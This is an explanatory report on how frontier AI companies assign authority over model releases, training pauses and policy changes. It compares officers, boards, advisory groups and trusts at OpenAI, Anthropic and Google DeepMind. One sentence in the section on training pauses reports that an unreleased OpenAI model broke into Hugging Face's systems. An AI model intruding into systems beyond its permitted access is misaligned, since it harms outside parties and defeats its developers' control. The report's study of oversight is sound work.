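# Who Decides on Frontier AI Releases and Compute Limits: Boards, Committees, Officers and Their Voting Power

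## The decisions and the bodies that take them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each of these five has published a document on how it will handle a new model that might be too dangerous to release, or to continue training, without stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. By December 2025, twelve companies had such a document, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

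These documents mostly cover tests and safeguards. A smaller part covers who reads the test results, who signs off, and who can stop a model that a colleague has already approved. That part matters a good deal because test results alone are rarely enough to make the decision.

### From training run to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for a model. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what it can reach. During internal deployment, the company's own staff or systems use the model, before or without public release. External deployment opens it to customers and the public. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances a stage. Such a point, where a named person or body must approve a model before it moves to wider use, is a release gate.

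Well before the first gate, someone has to decide whether to continue training. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, eight had conditions for halting development and nine had conditions for halting deployment. Companies did pause in 2026. That August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By then, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. A month later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based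 argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and was still drafting the framework for it.

During training, staff test the model for dangerous abilities, and someone must decide whether it has reached a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two such levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, so only a Critical finding affects the training run.

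These verdicts involve more judgment than the word "threshold" suggests. One way for a model to meet the automated research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is for AI progress to run at double its expected rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In Anthropic's worked example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for an effective gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Testing a single model can't measure that gain or show what caused it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) conceded that an earlier version of the threshold was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

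A company may also have to act before it has finished classifying a model. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model then in preparation. It had not yet classified Astra as Critical, but it paused any work on the model that did not meet its tighter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI made the final designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, and Astra became the first model it had placed at the Critical level. Somebody at OpenAI therefore had to decide how to treat the model during the roughly three weeks before that designation.

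The people who decide whether a threshold has been crossed work for the company that bears the consequences. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, reports Anthropic's own complaint that its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

The next decision is whether the safeguards suffice. OpenAI's test is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic recommends that developers at its thresholds make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. How demanding either standard is depends on whom the company has to persuade. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, describes the sequence for GPT-5 in its 2025 comparison of eight developers. OpenAI staff compiled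 test results into a report, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of leaders that reviews such results, concluded that the model had reached the High level. After outside testers had tried to break the safeguards, staff compiled a second report on them. The answer can differ between internal use and public release, because employees often work with tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product, and a model that helps to build its successor can do damage even if no customer uses it.

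Safeguards never remove all the danger, so someone must decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once they are in place. Engineers can report how often a filter fails, but whether that rate is acceptable depends on how the company and the world benefit. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must estimate the residual risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It may also argue that its marginal risk is low, meaning that its models add little to a danger that other companies' models create anyway. Williams and Freund note that under this approach a company could publish a report finding the risk unacceptably high and still release the model.

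A company may make several of these decisions at once. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of the next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei also set a 14-day wait before the company may use a newly trained model to research future ones, in effect an extra restriction on internal deployment. A company can also halt a release that has already begun, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

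### Officers, boards and owners

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, the board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business with other officers. An officer is a person with authority over part of the company's work. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy and approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models.

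An advisory group, such as OpenAI's SAG, is a set of people, usually senior staff, who review evidence and advise the officers. A board committee can have a similar name, but it consists of directors whom the full board has assigned a subject. It therefore ranks above the chief executive, whereas an internal advisory group normally ranks below. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of directors from the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

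OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) states the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form allows directors to refuse a profitable release, but it does not specify when they should do so or which officer or committee decides.

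A company can issue several classes of shares, and one class may have more votes than another or the sole right to fill certain board seats. Anthropic's *Announcements* records that the stock the company offered to the public in November 2026 was Class A common stock. A special share held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) carries the right to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, so an investor could buy a great deal of Class A stock without gaining the power to choose most of the board. A trust or foundation in this position holds its rights for a stated purpose and not for its own profit. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* reproduces the company's original description of the LTBT, in which five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic would come to elect a board majority within four years.

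### Six kinds of authority

At least six different powers affect a release, and one body can hold some of them without the others, so "Who decides?" is too broad a question.

| Authority | What the holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To recommend | Give advice that the decider may reject | OpenAI's SAG advises on whether safeguards suffice for deployment |
| To decide | Give the approval that lets a model proceed | Anthropic's chief executive and RSO approve Risk Reports and the deployment plans that follow |
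| To delay or veto | Hold a model back, for a time or for good | Anthropic's board and the LTBT must both approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk |
| To reverse | Undo someone else's decision | The SSC can overturn a decision by OpenAI's leadership |
| To appoint and remove | Choose who holds the other powers | The LTBT elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors |
| To amend the rules | Change who holds which power | Anthropic's board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy |

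The holder of a veto can block a model's release but cannot order one. The power to reverse a decision is stronger on paper. The Future of Life Institute quotes OpenAI's wording, under which the SSC "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action". Its value depends on timing, though. A committee that learns of a release a week late can still withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not one whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone could already download.

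The power of appointment works even more slowly. Anthropic's executives ordinarily approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the LTBT, so the trustees have no vote on the report itself. They can, however, replace directors, who can replace the chief executive. Executives may well take the trustees' views seriously for that reason, though outsiders can't easily tell how much. The following sections cover who holds each of the six powers at each company.

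### Policies and binding rules

Most of these powers rest on company policy, which the company can rewrite by its own procedure. A binding rule is one that somebody else can enforce or that the company's managers cannot change by themselves. It can come from the company's charter (its founding legal document, which usually takes a shareholder vote to alter), a contract, or law. The LTBT's right to elect directors is a binding rule because it attaches to a share and cannot be removed by editing a safety policy.

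Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes were small, but version 3.0, published in February 2026, was a full rewrite. It dropped what Anthropic had earlier described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was weaker than many readers believed, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they still prefer it to a promise the company would not keep.

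Anthropic's chief executive and the RSO can only propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board must approve them in consultation with the LTBT, and Anthropic promises to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so the executives cannot quietly rewrite the policy on their own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that Anthropic can change the contents whenever it likes, that nothing in them is a commitment, and that what remains is trust. This slightly overstates Anthropic's freedom to make changes, but he is right that nobody outside the company's own structure has to agree to them.

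Revisions to the policy can also add checks. Version 3.2, of April 2026, let the LTBT request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. A later version could remove that power. The trustees would have to be consulted but would have no vote, so their main protection is their power over board seats.

OpenAI's case is more awkward because the company was redrafting its rules just as they began to constrain it. The Free Press Journal reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds first outlined in it. There are respectable reasons to do that, since much of the document dated from 2023 and OpenAI was tightening several safeguards at the same time.

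The law makes some of this binding, though less than one might expect. Under California's Senate Bill 53, as excerpted by METR, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A company that ignores its published framework therefore breaks the law, but it writes that framework itself. Anthropic handles its statutory duties in separate compliance documents, so it is unclear whether breaching its Responsible Scaling Policy would also breach the statute. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI undertake to base go/no-go decisions on whether the risks are acceptable, and to assign responsibility for overseeing and managing those risks, but they choose whom to assign. Other legal duties depend on how much computation a training run uses, which belongs with the question of who can limit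 or stop training.

### Unpublished voting rules

These documents often omit how a group reaches its decision. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta leaves release decisions to a "leadership team" without making clear who is on it, and that xAI does not explicitly define how it reaches deployment decisions. It lists several councils that might review a response plan at Google DeepMind, but only as examples ("such as"). It found no public safety framework for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The comparison includes no quorum, required majority or rule for ties.

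Anthropic names the chief executive and the RSO as jointly making the final determination on a Risk Report, but its procedure for the reports has no rule for what happens if they disagree. If both must consent, the RSO alone can block a release, but if the chief executive's view prevails, the RSO is only an adviser. The mathematical theory of voting power starts from a list of which groups of voters can pass a proposal, so applying it to these two officers requires an assumption about which reading is right.

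## How release decisions are made by executives at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives every final decision on deployment to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, which avoids the possible disagreement between two officers at Anthropic. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises that person, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision. Nearly all of these rules are in Appendix B, which is one page long. The rest of the document mostly concerns the evidence that the decision-maker sees.

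OpenAI last revised the framework on 15 April 2025. It promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), but gave no date and no new decision rules. Two weeks later, when it placed Astra at the Critical level, OpenAI still linked to the 2025 framework, although it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. At the end of September it was working on "a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Those practices concerned reinforcement learning, so that document may not cover who approves a release. No replacement for the 2025 framework seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 2025 rules still apply.

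### The evidence that reaches OpenAI's leadership

OpenAI begins its formal process only if its framework covers the deployment. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risk. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release externally, and agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only employees will use them. A major change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, also counts. An incremental update normally doesn't, unless the model's abilities have jumped unexpectedly.

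The SAG mostly advises, but it makes the final determination in ambiguous cases. It also approves OpenAI's threat models, which are written accounts of how a given ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI uses these accounts to set its capability thresholds. "Severe harm" here means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Staff run automated tests on each covered model. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff submit the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The SAG can determine that the model has crossed a capability threshold, determine that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert attackers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. OpenAI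 describes the "not crossed" finding only for models that stayed below the indicative thresholds. A model that scored higher would presumably get a deep dive or be found to have crossed the capability threshold without one, although the SAG is supposed to use holistic judgment throughout.

OpenAI's announcement about Astra on 7 August shows how little of this process is visible from outside. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that evaluations over the previous few days, together with expert assessments, "have led us to conclude last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. "Us" could mean the SAG, the chief executive, or both. Appendix B includes a fast track for urgent risks, in which the SAG's chair coordinates with leadership on an immediate response. An overnight conclusion would fit that process, but it would also fit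 an informal meeting.

Once a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It must match each plausible route to severe harm with specific safeguards, describe how well they work, estimate the residual risk, and state any notable limitations of the information. OpenAI separately considers harm by malicious users who exploit the model and harm by a model whose aims differ from those its developers intended. Safeguards against malicious users might include monitoring that catches them before they do large-scale damage, while those against the model include restricting its internet access. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, because they can reuse those it has already tested.

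The SAG reads both reports and also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. It can then reach one of three findings:

- It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and recommends deployment.
- It wants further evaluation of the safeguards before it makes up its mind.
- It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends different deployment conditions or stronger safeguards.

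The findings available to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) do not include a plain recommendation against ever releasing the model. Even the third finding comes with suggestions for making a release acceptable, and OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is a reasonable request at a company that ships new models often, but it means the SAG starts from a proposed deployment and looks for conditions that would let it go ahead.

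Every recommendation then goes to leadership, which Appendix B defines as the chief executive or a designee. Leadership makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. Its decision must be "informed by" the SAG's recommendation, but it can reject that recommendation. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though access to highly sensitive information is limited. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. It does not explicitly promise to tell the public when leadership has overruled the SAG, though an employee with the summary could probably infer this.

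### The SAG's dependence on leadership

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the SAG and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair, a role that OpenAI expects to rotate, makes any final decisions the group needs. The framework doesn't set the number of members, a quorum or a required majority. If most members think a safeguard is inadequate and the chair disagrees, nothing in Appendix B prevents the chair from recommending deployment on the group's behalf.

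The SAG has no vote on releases, and it cannot block one by delaying. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the SAG's participation and that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". If the SAG keeps asking for further evaluation as a launch date approaches, the release is held up only for as long as leadership is willing to wait.

This arrangement is defensible because it makes one identifiable person answerable for the decision and lets the company act quickly in an emergency. The clause also favours caution, because the chief executive can withdraw a model without first assembling a committee. OpenAI also wants the group to have a mix of continuity and fresh perspectives, which yearly terms make easy.

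The SAG's members depend for their seats on the person whose launches they assess. They are also OpenAI leaders whose regular jobs depend on the same management. Leadership can drop a difficult member by letting the term run out, and the framework has no rule on removal during a term. This doesn't show that SAG members hold back, and they may well be willing to object, but the rules don't protect them if they do.

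The staff who write the two reports have even less protection. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which team compiles them, so leadership can reorganise the safety teams, or move the work between them, without amending the framework. Appendix B mentions a "safety organization leader" who oversees the framework with the SAG, but gives that person no approval right.

The chief executive or a designee also decides on changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, after the SAG reviews each proposal and makes a recommendation. The chief executive can therefore change the procedure that governs their own decisions, though Appendix B allows the board to reverse a decision or order a different course. It also gives the SSC visibility into the process and the right to demand reports.

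This control extends to a rule about competitors. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. These conditions are fairly demanding, but the framework has no separate approver for them, so the same person decides through the ordinary process.

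### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to satisfy the law. It is both the framework that California's Senate Bill 53 requires the company to publish and the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must have under the European Union's Code of Practice. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the company keeps the two documents separate partly because the laws define risk differently. The newer document covers, among other things, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An attack that killed 100 people would meet that definition but fall far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands.

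The new document mostly adds names of companies rather than people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. That gives a second board some formal connection to the subject, but OpenAI does not give the Irish directors an explicit right to approve or refuse a particular model.

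The passage on residual risk also doesn't identify who approves a model. If the risk is within acceptable levels, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" and may be deployed. OpenAI requires a written justification of why the risk is acceptable, informed by the SAG and, where available, external experts. OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment governance.

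Senate Bill 53 obliges OpenAI to comply with its published frontier framework, but the rule that the chief executive or a designee must decide is in the other document. OpenAI describes that document as its own approach, not as its legal compliance framework. A court would have to decide whether the cross-reference makes Appendix B enforceable. If it is not enforceable, OpenAI could probably change who decides without changing the text that the law requires it to follow.

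Changes to the legal document follow a different route from changes to the Preparedness Framework. The SAG, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, several compliance and security officers, and executive leadership may propose changes to the legal document. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary. The company then presents material updates to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. That wording is vaguer than "for approval", and is weak evidence that either body can veto an update.

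### Reviews between stages and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra

The two frameworks concentrate on deployment, but a model can cause harm well before it is deployed. The formal process in the 2025 framework covers an internal-only model mainly if it is an agent that substantially advances the frontier. The framework also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The safety reviews between stages that OpenAI described in November 2026 apply more generally. Staff may take the determinations from these reviews to the SAG but are not required to, so it seems that a model could reach OpenAI's employees without the SAG discussing it, at least if no one thought it was a difficult case.

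OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers objected. The company confirmed in November that it had held the model back, but that doesn't show who gave the order. Under Appendix B, it should have been the chief executive or a designee, unless the board stepped in.

The SAG may have found the safeguards insufficient, and leadership may have agreed. Alternatively, leadership may have acted without the SAG, or may have approved the release and then changed its mind when the researchers objected. GPT-6.1 was also an update to a line of models that OpenAI had already assessed, so the company may not have prepared a full new set of reports for it.

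The researchers had no formal power to stop the release, although the framework allows any employee to raise concerns about a possible violation, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate them. The case is therefore decent evidence that staff objections can change an outcome at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about the SAG, whose part in it, if any, is unclear. It looks easier to tell who decided on Anthropic's pause of 30 November because Dario Amodei announced it personally, although he may not have made the decision alone.

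### Who writes, approves and is informed at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest. Its main decision procedure concerns the Risk Report. Anthropic's subject-matter experts carry out the assessment and write the draft. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on "any downstream deployment or development plans".

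After approving the report, the two officers promptly send it to the board and the LTBT, together with their decisions and the internal feedback. The feedback lets directors and trustees see whether the executives disregarded their own experts. At least 200 employees also receive the full report. All staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions, whereas OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary.

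Anthropic's board and the LTBT have a vote only if marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. OpenAI leaves the similar judgment about competitors to its ordinary process, so Anthropic has bound its executives more tightly on this point. But Anthropic's executives first characterise their own argument, and in a report that rests on several considerations, they could present marginal risk as a minor one. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides what counts as a "major role". The RSO makes judgment calls on interpreting the policy, which suggests that the RSO would decide this too.

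Anthropic has published a nearly complete voting rule, which companies rarely do, but it governs outside review of Risk Reports rather than model releases. The company must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model past the automated research threshold and is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it is. Any one of the four is enough, so the other three cannot outvote the trust.

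The RSO's duties beyond Risk Reports include reviewing major contracts and making sure the policy has enough resources. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary compliance officer, and probably better informed. But Kaplan's main job is to help produce the models that the RSO has to approve. The policy contains no rule on who appoints or dismisses the RSO. It does protect staff who complain about the RSO's conduct by requiring that at least one board member receive the complaint.

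### What changed after version 2.2

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite left the final determinations with the chief executive and the RSO, who already made them under version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. The rewrite changed what they approve and when the board and the trust find out.

Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment of each model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines raw computation with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in training and prompting. The RSO could also order an assessment at any time. Staff then had to show in a Capability Report that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If the chief executive and the RSO accepted the argument, the existing safeguards were enough. If not, Anthropic would treat the model as though it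 had crossed the threshold, and had to show in a second report that it had put the stronger safeguards in place.

Under the earlier version, the two officers had to share a decision to proceed and the underlying report with the board and the LTBT "before moving forward". In version 3.4, they share them after approval. Neither version gives the directors or trustees a vote in the ordinary case, but only notice before a launch gives a director time to call the chief executive first.

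Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports periodically rather than with each new model. Each report covers the models that the company has already deployed by a date up to 30 days before publication, so the chief executive and the RSO approve the reports on most public models after customers have begun using them. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the approval procedure for Risk Reports doesn't explicitly cover these analyses.

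The clearest indication of who approves an individual model's release at Anthropic is the list of the RSO's duties, which includes approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions" based on the company's risk assessments. That item doesn't mention the chief executive, though a major release without the chief executive's agreement seems unlikely. When the RSO and chief executive approve a Risk Report, they can also approve future plans, and one such approval might cover several launches. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also describes a review process that comes before internal deployment. In later reports, the company must revisit certain internal deployments made between reports, explaining how it made the decisions and whether they still look reasonable.

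Some authority moved to the LTBT rather than to the executives. In version 2.2, the footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked them was part of the rule on policy changes, which implies that the board would have had to approve the relaxation and that Anthropic would only have consulted the LTBT. Under version 3.4, the LTBT has its own vote when the company relies heavily on that kind of argument about competitors.

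### The pause commitment

The most controversial change in version 3.0 concerned actions that earlier versions had made mandatory. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of the policy required a pause if safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 2.2 set out a similar requirement in detail. If a model needed the stronger security standard and Anthropic didn't yet meet it, the chief executive and the RSO could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Without those measures, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, for a security failure, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any comparable or more capable model until it met the standard.

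Under these rules, the two officers judged whether the safeguards were adequate, but if they found them inadequate, the policy fixed the consequence. They could avoid it only by invoking the competitor exception or asking the board to amend the policy. Under version 3.4, the same officers can conclude that a risk is high in absolute terms and still continue, as long as they explain in the Risk Report why the benefits justify it. The board and the LTBT become involved only if the explanation depends heavily on marginal risk.

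Anthropic bases the change on a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so no company can secure the outcome they would all prefer by acting alone. If one company pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The pause could then leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it rewrote the policy, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry and a more modest plan for itself, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

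Anthropic still commits to delay in some cases, depending on what its competitors are doing. If it has developed or is about to develop a model past the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it at least matches their overall risk reduction. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so but won't necessarily delay.

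These conditions reverse the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, inadequate safeguards meant a pause unless Anthropic could identify a reckless competitor. Now they create a duty to delay only if Anthropic has good evidence that it is far ahead or that all its rivals are careful. The common case falls between these scenarios, with two or three companies close together and no one outside a company knowing exactly how good its safeguards are. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will then have to use its best judgment. In practice, the chief executive and the RSO would mostly make that judgment.

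The critics' complaint is partly about trust. thezvi argues that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on, and that this makes coordination harder, both among the companies and between companies and governments. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance, but doesn't think this undoes the harm. Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, argued for the new approach because he thought the specific commitments had been a mistake from the start. thezvi replies that withdrawing even a mistaken promise does harm.

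Another objection concerns Anthropic's conduct when it is ahead. thezvi reports the commentator Peter Wildeford's view that voluntary self-governance has largely failed if Anthropic doesn't meet the standards it recommends for everyone. Anthropic says those standards are what safety requires across the industry, so if it does less, it presumably falls short of what safety requires. thezvi sees some value in what he describes as veto points on big capability advances for the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT. That description overstates the power of the board and the LTBT, at least under version 3.4, which gives them a vote on a report only in the marginal risk case.

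Anthropic's argument is strongest where it would be pausing alone and its competitors would take no notice. It is a weaker reason to give executives discretion in every other case. Anthropic could have kept the old rule as the default and required the board and the LTBT to approve each departure from it. That would have allowed for reckless competitors without leaving the decision to executives. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, so executives evidently can stop without a binding commitment. But they chose the length and scope of those pauses themselves, and could also choose to end them.

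Anthropic also clarified that it may pause whenever it sees fit, in version 3.1 of its policy in April 2026, after readers had found the earlier wording unclear. In November it activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. If that part was the automated research threshold, the commitments to delay that depend on competitors could now apply. Anthropic also plans to produce a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), because policies against dangerous deployment may need accompanying rules on the speed of research.

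### The six kinds of authority at the two companies

The table shows the written rules as of early December 2026. It uses version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy for Anthropic and the 2025 Preparedness Framework for OpenAI, with the legal document added where it differs.

| Authority | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| To recommend | The SAG, whose chair settles its position | Subject-matter experts draft the Risk Report; other staff and usually outsiders comment |
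| To decide | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the RSO, with no published rule for disagreement |
| To delay or veto | The SAG can ask for more tests, but leadership need not wait; the board can order a different course | The board and the LTBT can each refuse a report that relies heavily on marginal risk; either officer can block if both must consent |
| To reverse | The board, with the SSC reviewing decisions | No specific rule in the policy; the board has its general authority over the chief executive |
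| To appoint and remove | Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair each year; no rule on removal during a term | No rule in the policy on who appoints or removes the RSO |
| To amend the rules | Leadership, after a recommendation from the SAG; the legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework | The chief executive and the RSO propose; the board approves after consulting the LTBT |

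## Who approves releases at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish the titles of the people who approve a release, although two passages of Meta's framework give different versions of the rule. Microsoft assigns the decision to a group of executives but does not give the group's size, and Google assigns it to an unnamed internal body. It is hard to find any rule for who approves releases at xAI.

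### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to version 3.1 on 17 April. This was still the newest version in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026). Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm.

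Staff assess a new frontier model against these levels before its first external deployment. If the model reaches none of them, Google deems the risk acceptable, so this assessment alone can clear a model under the framework. Google writes that "we" make the assessment, with internal and external experts "as needed", and does not assign the final decision to any particular office.

If the model does reach a level, staff build safeguards, test them and estimate the residual risk. A model at a Critical level also needs a safety case. Google can deploy the model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. Google applies the same rule to high-risk internal deployments of models that reach its levels for accelerating AI research or evading human oversight. It does not require this approval for further development, so the governance function has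 no stated power over a training run.

Whoever sits on this body has broad discretion. They may consider how widely Google plans to deploy the model, how often related incidents have happened, and, when assessing misuse risk, whether other companies' public models are as capable and have weaker safeguards. Unlike Anthropic, Google has no extra approver for releases that rely heavily on this comparison with other companies' models. The governance function can also let a small number of trusted testers use a model before staff have finished the full capability assessment.

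Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months before version 3.1, gives the best clue to who the governance function is. It describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases". This forum is probably the governance function, or one of several, but Google does not explicitly connect the two terms. Google also does not say who sits on the forum, who chairs it or what happens if they disagree.

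Several councils operate alongside the forum. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams that run them. Its co-chairs are the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the vice president for responsibility, Helen King. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. The AGI Futures Council makes recommendations on long-term questions. Its members are senior Google managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and it is the only one of these bodies that Google describes as including directors.

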